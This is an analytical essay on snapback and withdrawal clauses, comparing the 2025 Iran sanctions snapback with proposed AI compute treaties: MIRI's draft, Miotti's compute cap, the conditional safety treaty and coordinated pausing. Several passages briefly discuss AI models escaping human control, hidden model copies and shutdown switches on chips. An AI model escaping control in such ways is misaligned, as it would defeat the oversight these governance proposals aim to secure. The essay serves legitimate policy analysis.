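On 28 August 2025, the E3's envoys sent the Council their foreign ministers' notification (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*). The ministers argued that they had already been through the complaint procedure, which they started on 14 January 2020. If they had needed to start it again on 28 August, the full 65 days would have ended on 1 November, two weeks after the snapback expired, so their ability to use the snapback depended on whether the 2020 complaint still counted.

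The expiry date gave the E3 a reason to act after six years of delay, but it also left little time to test Iran's late concessions. Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement on inspections in Cairo on 9 September. Russia called this serious progress, while France said that Iran had still not resumed cooperation in practice or revealed where its enriched uranium was. Without the deadline, the Europeans could have waited a few months to see whether Iran let inspectors in. A right to restore a compute limit should last as long as the limit is relaxed, so that no party has to use the right just because it is about to expire.

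### The votes and the objections

South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency in September, submitted the required draft to continue the sanctions relief. On 19 September the draft received four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Nine members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft fell five votes short of adoption, so it failed without a veto. Russia denied that the procedure had any legal basis but voted for the draft because it would have kept the sanctions lifted.

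A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal and Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026. An early Russian version would also have stopped the Council from considering the deal's implementation during those six months, which would have disabled the snapback. Russia and China had since removed that clause, but they still asked for no specific concessions from Iran. The proposal failed by the same margin on 26 September. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September.

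The Russian envoy told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Araghchi called any effort to revive the sanctions "null and void". China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal, which it said had left Iran no choice but to scale back its compliance.

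Russia set out its most detailed legal objections in a foreign ministry statement that its deputy envoy sent to the Council (Polyanskiy, 2025, *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*). Russia mainly argued that the E3 had skipped a required stage, because the Joint Commission had never met to consider the European complaint of January 2020, and that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in October 2023. The E3 answered that the coordinator had acknowledged their complaint on the day they made it, that the participants had agreed to allow more time, and that the commission had met about it on 26 February 2020.

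Britain also argued that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance. This fits the resolution well, which only "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedures first. The deal is stricter, because a notification is supposed to describe the complaining state's good-faith efforts to exhaust those procedures. The E3 described such efforts, so I don't think the stricter text clearly defeats their case.

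### Sanctions in force, monitors blocked

The default rule restored the sanctions, but monitoring them required ordinary decisions, which Russia and China could block. The old resolutions provided for a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to investigate violations. In August 2025, Security Council Report relayed a warning that the two countries might obstruct both, and they later did.

A year later the committee still had no chair and could not work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia and China had rejected all eight experts proposed for the panel in April. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate for a year, although eleven members supported it. In *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*, Britain's envoy, MacIntosh,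 said the panel would no longer operate but the sanctions still bound every UN member. The United States planned to set up a monitoring group outside the UN instead, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

Iran said in a letter of 2 December that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that nobody had a mandate even to report on it (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*). The returning sanctions also did not remove Iran's enriched uranium. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) cites the IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, which inspectors had been unable to verify since the bombing in June 2025.

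A compute snapback would need to restore the inspectors as well as the limit. The treaty could keep them employed and funded throughout any relaxation, so that no party could block their return. It could also require a named official to certify, after the thirty days, that the limit was back in force. Certification matters more for compute than for sanctions, because American and European sanctions still hurt Iran if Russia ignores them, but the United States would be unlikely to keep to 10^25 FLOP if China insisted that the limit was still 10^26.

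### A snapback for training compute

Take the earlier example of a relaxation, in which a scientific panel approves a control method and the limit rises from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A party later finds that the method fails, or that another party is cheating. It notifies the rest, and the old limit returns unless they vote to keep the higher one. The power to restore the limit depends on the voting rule. With thirty parties, the possibilities include:

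| Motion | Votes needed | Who can bring the old limit back |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the old limit | Two thirds | 20 parties together |
| Keep the higher limit | Two thirds | Any 11 that withhold their votes |
| Keep the higher limit | Two thirds, including the United States and China | Either of those two alone, or any 11 |
| Keep the higher limit | All parties | Any party alone |

The third rule is closest to the Security Council's. It would make a relaxation easier to accept, because either Washington or Beijing could reverse a mistake without the other's consent. But it would also let a government that was behind restore the limit just as its rival was about to start a large run. Requiring evidence of a listed event, such as a failed safety test, would make this harder. Unlike the states that restored sanctions on Iran, a party that restored a compute limit would have to obey it, which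 should discourage some frivolous complaints.

Thirty days would be too long to leave the higher limit in place. At 40 percent of peak performance, 100,000 H100 chips can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so a developer could start one when it heard of the complaint and finish before the vote took effect. The full 65 days of the Iranian procedure would leave time for two such runs. The parties could instead apply the old limit provisionally from the day of the notification and lift it if they voted to keep the higher one.

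The parties to a compute agreement would also have to decide what happens to training runs already under way when restrictions return. Resolution 2231 protected contracts that companies had signed before sanctions returned, as long as the contracts complied with the deal. A similar exemption for training runs would encourage developers to start large runs whenever they expected a complaint. Without an exemption, developers would lose money by stopping their runs, but they could save their partly trained models and resume training if the parties later decided to keep the higher limit.

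The comparison with sanctions is weakest once training has finished, because a government can freeze a bank account again but cannot reverse a model's training. Even enriched uranium is easier to remove than a model that may have hidden copies, since Iran could dilute the uranium or ship it abroad, as the deal required for any excess. Smaller models trained on a large model's output may also gain some of its abilities while staying under the old compute limit.

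The data centres would remain too. If a state expanded from 10,000 to 100,000 H100s during the relaxation, it could pass a restored limit of 10^25 FLOP in about three days instead of 29. The Iran deal addressed a similar problem by putting excess centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into storage under continuous IAEA monitoring. A compute treaty could require the same for chips above the number each state had before the relaxation.

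A snapback can therefore block further large training runs but cannot undo one that has already finished. That may be enough if the danger grows gradually over several generations of models, or if the parties mainly want to stop a rival from pulling further ahead. If a single model could escape control, the snapback would come too late. The parties could reduce that risk by raising the limit in small steps and keeping the first models trained at each step in monitored facilities until they had tested them.

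## The MIRI draft: a state may leave only after giving up its chips

The Iran deal had no exit clause, and the United States left it in a day. MIRI's draft AI agreement, by contrast, would require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, send its large clusters of AI chips abroad or destroy them. After it left, the remaining members could still strike its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build what the agreement forbids.

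MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in September 2025 to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two colleagues who want an international ban on superintelligence. The team admitted there that it was "not well-versed in international law". Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the draft around the United States and China. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and expect governments to negotiate the real text. Some of the gaps described below are therefore to be expected in a sketch, but governments would have to close them before signing a similar agreement.

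### The limits and the two states that control them

The agreement would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can say in advance how much training would produce such a system, so the draft restricts training by size:

- Developers may not train any model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- They may not use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which means further training of an existing model. All training of models that predate the agreement counts as post-training.
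- Between 10^22 FLOP and these ceilings, they must report the run in advance, obtain approval and accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, they need no permission.

Some companies had already trained models with more compute than the top limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. People could go on using these models. Developers have released many of them for anyone to download, so no government could recall them. The post-training limit is meant to stop people from improving them much. Under the draft, inspectors would count operations both as performed and as converted to 16-bit, and use the higher figure, so a developer would gain nothing by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

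Members would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into facilities that they declare and open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than most hobbyists could afford. Running in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the monitoring rule but would find it impractical to break the ban.

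The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, because such progress would make a fixed threshold less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. This is slightly faster than halving every eight months, the rate used earlier.

The two versions differ most in who governs the agreement. The September version would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with a larger council, as MIRI's *Article III* and MIRI's *Article IV* set out:

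| | September 2025 | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| Usual voting rule | Majority | Consensus |
| Approval of a monitored run | Automatic if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though it can extend the time | Written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
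| Inspection of a suspected site | Majority of the Council | Consensus of the Council |

In the current text, a Coalition Technical Body replaces the agency's staff. It does the daily work, but each Council member can veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller Council by arguing that the United States and China lead in AI and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to consent. The two countries would probably find the new arrangement easier to accept, but neither could be outvoted, which weakens almost every provision on pausing, disputes and exit.

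### Three ways to stop training

Article IV explicitly allows the technical body to pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the body considers the runs safe. The September text gave the agency the same power in almost the same words. Neither version defines "worrisome", sets a maximum length for the pause or provides an appeal beyond the ordinary dispute procedure.

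The veto makes the current order less predictable. The United States could use it to cancel a pause on an American company's run. China could veto a decision that a paused run was safe to resume, and the pause might then never end. The draft does not specify whether a veto can block both kinds of decision, but its wording covers both.

The inspectors have a simpler way to stop training, because any run above 10^22 FLOP needs both an American and a Chinese signature. Either government could halt all new monitored runs, in the other's territory or in a third country, by telling its inspectors not to sign, and they need not give a reason. Under the September text, though, a run could go ahead if the agency did nothing. The United States and China might refrain from abusing this power against each other because each needs the other's signature, but a third country would have no signature to withhold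 in return.

The head of the technical body, the Director-General, can also change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. Lowering the top limit from 10^24 to 10^23 would in effect pause every run between the two. This change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, whereas the Article IV order continues until somebody lifts it. The Director-General could use both in an emergency, but the draft does not explain how they interact or which kind of danger each is meant for.

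None of these powers covers the use of a finished model. Scher and colleagues concede that supervising what trained models do would require more invasive controls, and cite this as a reason to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Article VII comes closest, requiring operators to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing. That would stop a model from running in the facility, but a copy could still run elsewhere.

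### Disputes, amendments and the end of the limits

Under Article XI, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The article is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, the Executive Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to surrender AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the protective actions described below.

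This procedure is meant to be fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before they act on their own. Yet the Council has no deadline, and it decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Each could also block inspections of suspected sites on its territory, because the 24 hours a host has to admit inspectors begin only when the Council decides. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own verification efforts, using their intelligence services and everything the technical body learns. In a serious dispute between the two, each would rely on its own intelligence, much as the United States did when it accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty.

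Article XIV lets the Council amend the agreement by consensus. Other members may send suggestions and attend a review conference every three years. The MIRI paper says major revisions require substantial support from the parties, but the draft text requires the support of only two, the United States and China. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, though a treaty may provide otherwise, as this one appears to. If the United States and China halved the permitted cluster size, France could object, but it would have to either comply or give up its chips and leave.

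A related objection is that the agreement would encourage authoritarianism, since it requires governments to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, one to ten people could end up in charge of it. They also suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral controls as safeguards. Their answer deals more with the power of governments over citizens than with the power of two governments over all the others.

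The agreement has no end date, so the rule on amendments also decides how the limits end. Either the United States or China could keep them in place indefinitely. The authors suggest some conditions for lifting them:

- Researchers have solved problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) for years, and experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence.
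- Governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A single AI project, monitored by the whole world, proceeds with caution.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that leaders may want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability. These conditions appear in the report's discussion and not in the agreement's articles, so meeting them would not oblige anyone to raise a limit. In announcing the report, the MIRI team said the halt "could mean decades".

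Some people who share Scher and colleagues' worries think a much shorter pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon take over alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be unsafe. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but argue that it would be easier to shorten a long halt than to discover too late that a short one was inadequate. That is reasonable if both governments remain willing to lift the limits. But each government has a veto, and there is no agreed test for when the limits should end, so a government that had come to like them for other reasons could refuse to lift them.

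### What Article XV requires

Article XV deals with duration and withdrawal in four paragraphs:

1. The agreement lasts indefinitely.
2. A party may withdraw under an extraordinary events clause. It must notify the technical body twelve months in advance.
3. During those months it must help the technical body and the Council's members certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and assets such as equipment for making advanced chips, to a place under control that the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable.
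4. After it has left, other states may still take protective actions against it.

Under the current draft, a departing state would hand its chips to custodians chosen by the United States and China. The September version differed mainly in giving oversight to the new agency, according to MIRI's *Article XV*.

The second paragraph follows the NPT almost word for word, but leaves out the requirements to state reasons and to notify the other parties and the Security Council. This is a loss, because a government that receives an announcement without reasons has less to negotiate about during the year. North Korea's stated reasons in 1993 were poor, but they helped the United States work out what to offer.

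The MIRI draft cites two precedents for its notice period: the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days, and the Outer Space Treaty, which requires a year. It adopts the longer period to allow time for removing the chips. It acknowledges that requiring removal goes further than the withdrawal clauses its authors could readily find. The European Union's 2005 proposal for the NPT came close, but would have made departing states give up only imported equipment.

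The draft defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre technology or anything finer, a class that includes the processors in phones and laptops. A country with a semiconductor industry would therefore lose much more than its AI data centres. At the 2025 price in the draft, the 100,000 H100s in one such data centre would cost about $3 billion. Private companies own most data centres of this kind, and the draft does not say who would compensate them.

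Replacing the chips would also be difficult, because under Article VI members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. The draft permits a former member to rent computing in members' monitored data centres, but Scher and colleagues note that members could cut off this access.

Article VI is also meant to prevent states from joining to equip themselves and then leaving, a concern NPT members had after North Korea's exit. Before approving a sale of chipmaking equipment, the Council must consider the risk that the buyer will withdraw. It can also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, so that no member builds up a large stockpile.

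Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. The MIRI draft suggests that it could accept the agreement's principles without becoming a party, as it does with the NPT. But a state that withdraws must clear the equipment "from its territory", and China regards Taiwan as part of its territory. If China withdrew, the text would leave open to dispute whether the world's most valuable chip factories had to close.

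### Is it still a right to leave?

Withdrawal under Article XV would free a state from inspections, reports and interviews with its researchers, but the state would still not be free to train large models. Scher and colleagues write that departing states "forgo the right to AI infrastructure". A country without large clusters would lose little by leaving. The United States and China would each have to give up an entire industry, so the states whose participation matters most could hardly use the right to withdraw.

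This condition makes sense given the MIRI draft's premises about superintelligence. If one careless project could kill everyone, a real right to leave would defeat the agreement's purpose, and the first departure might set off a race. The clause also treats a former member much like a state that never joined, since the agreement would deny chips to both. An agreement with no exit clause would express the same policy more plainly, but governments would probably be less willing to sign it.

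An extraordinary events clause exists for a state in danger, but Article XV could increase the danger. Suppose the United States learns that China has a secret training programme. If it withdrew under Article XV, it would spend the next year disabling its own chips while China continued to train. It would do far better to declare a material breach and suspend the limit, as it did with the INF Treaty in 2019. The draft has no suspension clause, so it neither prevents this nor provides an independent body to test the accusation first. Cheating in secret would also look better than withdrawing lawfully, which supports Finke's warning about governments that have no acceptable way out.

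The MIRI draft recognises that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, but it gives them no workable procedure. The Council could amend the limits, but only if the suspected cheater agreed.

### Protective actions and the UN Charter

Under Article XII, any party may take protective actions if it has credible evidence that a member, a non-member or a private group is working toward superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the agreement's limits. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the acting state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly identify its targets and say what would make it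 stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government.

The definition in Article II makes the trigger easier to meet than it looks, because it presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. A company that secretly trained another model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would satisfy that part of the test, even though dozens of such models were already in use in 2025. Proportionality would be a strong argument against bombing its data centre. But the acting state makes the first judgment, and the Council reviews it afterwards by consensus, so the United States and China could each block criticism of their own operations.

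The UN Charter forbids its members to threaten or use force against another state, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Both versions of the MIRI draft rely on Article 51. MIRI's *Article XII*, from September 2025, and the current text argue that the scale and speed of the threat from superintelligence may require states to act in self-defence before one exists.

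This stretches self-defence a long way. Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may use force when an attack on it is about to begin. But a training run is not an attack, and the government that permits it may intend no harm. The main fear behind the draft is that the resulting system would act on its own. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

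Scher and colleagues cite other cases, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that powerful states sometimes use force to stop weapons programmes, but not that international law allows it. Scher and colleagues also argue that an explicit threat deters better than an implicit one and makes it possible to write down safeguards against abuse. The safeguards are useful, but the Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use, and an article announcing possible strikes on non-members comes close to such a threat.

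Members could try to solve the problem by consenting to protective actions when they join. A government may invite foreign troops onto its territory, but lawyers disagree about whether it can consent years in advance to an attack that it opposes when the time comes. Under Article 103, a state's duties under the Charter also override conflicting duties under any other treaty. A similar case is the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, which gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to "take action" to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still disagree about whether those words could authorise force.

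Members can list duties that continue after a state leaves, as Article 70 of the Vienna Convention allows, but the duty to give up chips does not need to be listed because it applies during the notice year, when the state is still a party. Under Article XII, members promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression or to retaliate, but Article XV does not explicitly extend this promise beyond withdrawal. If attacked, a former member could argue that it had regained every right to defend itself. A state that never joined would have an even stronger case, since a treaty cannot impose duties on an outsider without its consent.

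The MIRI draft cites North Korea as a precedent for acting against a former party, because the Security Council imposed sanctions after the country's 2006 nuclear test. But the Council drew its authority from the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea, and the sanctions resolution did not authorise military strikes. A Security Council resolution adopted alongside the agreement would be a better legal foundation. The United States and China could vote for it, but Russia, Britain or France could veto it.

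### If the leaving state stops cooperating

MIRI's *Summary* describes Article XV as a process for "orderly withdrawal" and lists it among the draft's alternatives to military conflict. It would serve that purpose only if the leaving state cooperated. Suppose a state gives notice in January and expels the inspectors in March, with all its chips still in place. It has broken the agreement, but nothing in the text extends its membership. The draft requires it to give up its chips within a year of giving notice, but doesn't make this a condition of withdrawal. On a literal reading, the state would leave the following January with its chips.

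The Ottawa Convention expressly delays withdrawal for a member at war. A compute treaty could likewise provide that no withdrawal takes effect until inspectors have certified the removal of the chips. The remaining members would then have a clearer legal claim against an uncooperative state, but they would still need a way to make it comply. Meanwhile, 10,000 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed could pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

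The draft also sets no timetable within the year for giving up the chips. A leaving state would want to keep them until the last weeks, partly because it may revoke its notice under the Vienna Convention and might then need them again. The other states would want the chips gone early, while inspectors still had time to search for hidden ones. Storing the chips abroad in the first months would suit both sides better than destroying them, since the leaving state could recover them if it decided to stay.

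The text does not remove a member from the Council when it gives notice, so for a year a departing United States or China could veto the custodian for its own chips and any finding that it was failing to cooperate. After it left, the other country would be the only original member remaining, and could amend the agreement alone if nobody else had joined by then. The 15-member council in the September draft would have avoided both problems, because the remaining members could have outvoted the one that was leaving.

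Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to exit are hard to make effective. They write that North Korea pursued nuclear weapons despite sanctions and that the consequences "did not prove sufficient" to stop it. They also consider the objection that their plan is too risky because it lets the chips exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a state that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues would still keep the chips because people benefit from existing AI services, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. This optimism is hardest to share during the notice year, when verification inside a country depends on a government that has already decided to leave.

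They therefore mention three stronger devices that the draft does not require:

- The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that let either permanently shut down the other's chips.
- Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew their licences.
- Countries could place important AI infrastructure in third states, which could confiscate it if the owner withdrew.

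The first two would work without the leaving state's help, as long as its engineers could not disable the mechanism. The paper cites an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, so they would not be ready for an agreement signed soon. Mutual switches would also let either country destroy the other's AI industry during an unrelated crisis, or by mistake. Licences that lapse are safer, because a government that let one expire could restore the chips by renewing it. Hosting chips abroad needs no new technology, but the United States and China would have to find countries that both trusted and that neither could pressure into returning the chips.

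## Proposals that pause training by threshold or after a failed test

The MIRI draft sets a fixed limit on training and also lets officials pause any run that worries them. Other proposals rely more on a single trigger. Andrea Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would ban all training above a set amount of compute, whatever the resulting model could do. The conditional AI safety treaty, from 2025, would allow large runs until public testers found an unacceptable risk. Coordinated pausing, a 2023 scheme for AI companies, would have several developers stop work after one model failed a test by showing a dangerous ability.

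### A compute cap

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) offered governments a short template treaty, which later papers credit to him and Akash Wasil. Each party must prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold may continue if they show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. Systems below the Danger Threshold face no new rules.

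The ban on possession goes much further than a pause. Anyone who had downloaded one of the dozens of existing models above 10^24 FLOP would have had to delete it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, drops this idea and would let people keep running existing models because they are not catastrophically dangerous.

Miotti's definition of a FLOP covers only 32-bit operations, but developers do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Under a literal reading of that definition, a huge training run could contain very few operations that count.

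The treaty also bans human-level AI regardless of the amount of compute used, and defines it as human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Miotti and Wasil's companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), says that existing systems already matched or beat people on a variety of such tasks. A government could have argued in 2023 that the leading models were illegal under this article, and the treaty doesn't appoint anyone to settle such a dispute.

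The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, which Miotti expects them to lower as algorithms improve. The text contains no voting rule for these meetings. It gives an international agency the power to adjust both thresholds, but commits the parties only to negotiate in good faith about creating that agency. If those talks stalled, the parties would probably need a formal amendment to change a threshold.

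The agency may lift the moratorium once it has "compelling evidence" that it can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. It would also do research on powerful systems, so it would be judging its own competence. *Taking control* would let a secure multinational consortium work above the threshold while everyone else stopped, an exception the treaty text does not include. The consortium's security would solve only part of the problem if nobody knows how to control such a system.

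The withdrawal article in Miotti's text copies the extraordinary events clause of the NPT. A departing state sends its reasons to the UN Secretary-General, and its withdrawal takes effect six months after he receives them. Unlike the MIRI draft, Miotti's text lets the departing state keep its chips.

Its most practical provision on pausing is Article IV, which requires each government to prepare an emergency plan for stopping a training run and to test it regularly. A developer with 100,000 H100s would pass the threshold in about seven hours, and a government that had never practised would probably need longer than that to work out whom to contact.

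### An audit and a finding of unacceptable risk

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed the conditional treaty in TIME in November 2024. Member states would halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to escaping human control. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) developed the proposal in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and limited the pause to the model that poses the risk.

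They would leave most decisions to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would choose a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it over time. Developers could train above the threshold, but only under three kinds of audit:

- **Model audits.** An institute or another public body tests the model for dangerous abilities and tries to provoke harmful behaviour, at approved intervals during training. The testers can examine at least some of the model's inner workings as well as its answers.
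- **Security audits.** Accredited private firms check whether outsiders could steal the model.
- **Governance audits.** Private firms also check how the developer manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously.

If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, through misuse or loss of control, the member states must ensure that its development stops. Scholefield and colleagues do not require development to stop after a failed security or governance audit. This is a gap, because someone who stole a half-trained model could finish training it elsewhere.

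The text is ambiguous about who bears the burden of proof. It says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, which puts the burden on the developer. But it applies the pause if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. With today's tests, an honest institute often couldn't reach either conclusion. Training would then stop if the burden were on the developer and continue if it were on the institutes.

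It is also unclear how a network of institutes would reach a decision. Scholefield and colleagues propose no voting rule, end condition or exit clause. They expect each institute to accept the others' results, partly because only the home country's institute may have the clearance to examine a model closely. The American institute would then judge American models, and its Chinese counterpart would have to accept the results. China had no official institute when the proposal was written, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

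"Unacceptable" has no agreed numerical threshold either. The TIME article suggested keeping the chance of losing control below 0.002 percent a year, which it called the limit for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite a US goal of 0.01 percent a year for core damage in a new reactor. Engineers can estimate these risks for reactors because they know how the parts fail. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping control, so any figure an institute reported would be a guess.

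### Coordinated pausing and competition law

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed coordinated pausing for companies. As Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Testers check advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research.
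3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet certain safety thresholds.

The scope of a pause after a failed test depends on which models count as similar to the one that failed. If different companies' leading models share most of their methods, one failure could stop the whole industry. A rival that wanted to continue training would argue that its model was different, and it would know far more about that model than anyone who might disagree.

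Alaga and Schuett consider four versions, and Felstead assesses each under American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to restrict output without considering its benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", under which they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

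| Version | Why developers stop | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | Considerable, because they agree to produce less |
| Mutual auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor | Uncertain; the rule of reason might apply |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

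The auditor might help because courts are more lenient when an industry could not offer its product at all without some cooperation. Sports teams, for instance, have to agree on rules before they can play. Felstead thinks independent auditing with objective tests would give developers an arguable case for this leniency. The case would be hard to win, since companies already sell AI models without any such agreement.

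In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both new regulation and an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety.

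Under antitrust law, telling rivals about a failed test is fairly safe, but promising to pause training in response is risky. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that a 2014 government statement reassured companies that shared technical warnings about cyberattacks, but that it may not cover coordination on the pace of development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says existing statutes only partly protect agreements of this second kind.

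Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust risk AI companies take when they agree to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, replies that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. He thinks the companies should have presented their plan as joint work on safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such agreements needed special protection.

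A treaty could avoid this problem if each member wrote the duty to pause into its own law, because developers who stopped would then be obeying the law. The United States had no such law in late 2026. Bills in Congress would require mechanisms to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had passed, according to Tam's *United States*. The companies that paused training that year had no legal duty to do so.

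### One failed test under all three

Suppose an American developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s, which would take 87 days at 40 percent of peak throughput. On day 43, a test shows that the model can break into well-defended company networks without help. Suppose also that the safety institutes have set their threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and that the developer and its American rivals share a mutual auditor.

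| | Miotti's treaty | Conditional treaty | Coordinated pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops the run? | Reaching 10^24 FLOP, on day 3 | A finding of unacceptable risk, on day 43 or later | The test result, on day 43 |
| Who decides? | The US government, by counting operations | The safety institutes; the US government enforces | The auditor reports, and the developers have promised to stop |
| What else must stop? | All other training above 10^24 FLOP, and all use of such models | Nothing | Similar models at the other companies, and related publications |
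| When may the run resume? | When the parties or the agency raise or lift the threshold | Not stated; presumably once the institutes accept the risk | When the model meets the safety thresholds |

Under Miotti's treaty, the hacking model would never exist, so nobody would have to argue about the test. Under the conditional treaty, that argument would begin on day 43. The developer could say it would train the finished model to refuse criminal requests. The American institute might accept this, and the American government might also want the hacking ability for its own spies. Chinese officials would see a rival finishing a cyberweapon, but they would have no way to overrule the American finding under the conditional treaty.

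Coordinated pausing would act faster and stop more companies, but only those that had joined. A Chinese developer outside the scheme could continue training, and if its American rivals suddenly went quiet, it might infer that they had discovered something important.

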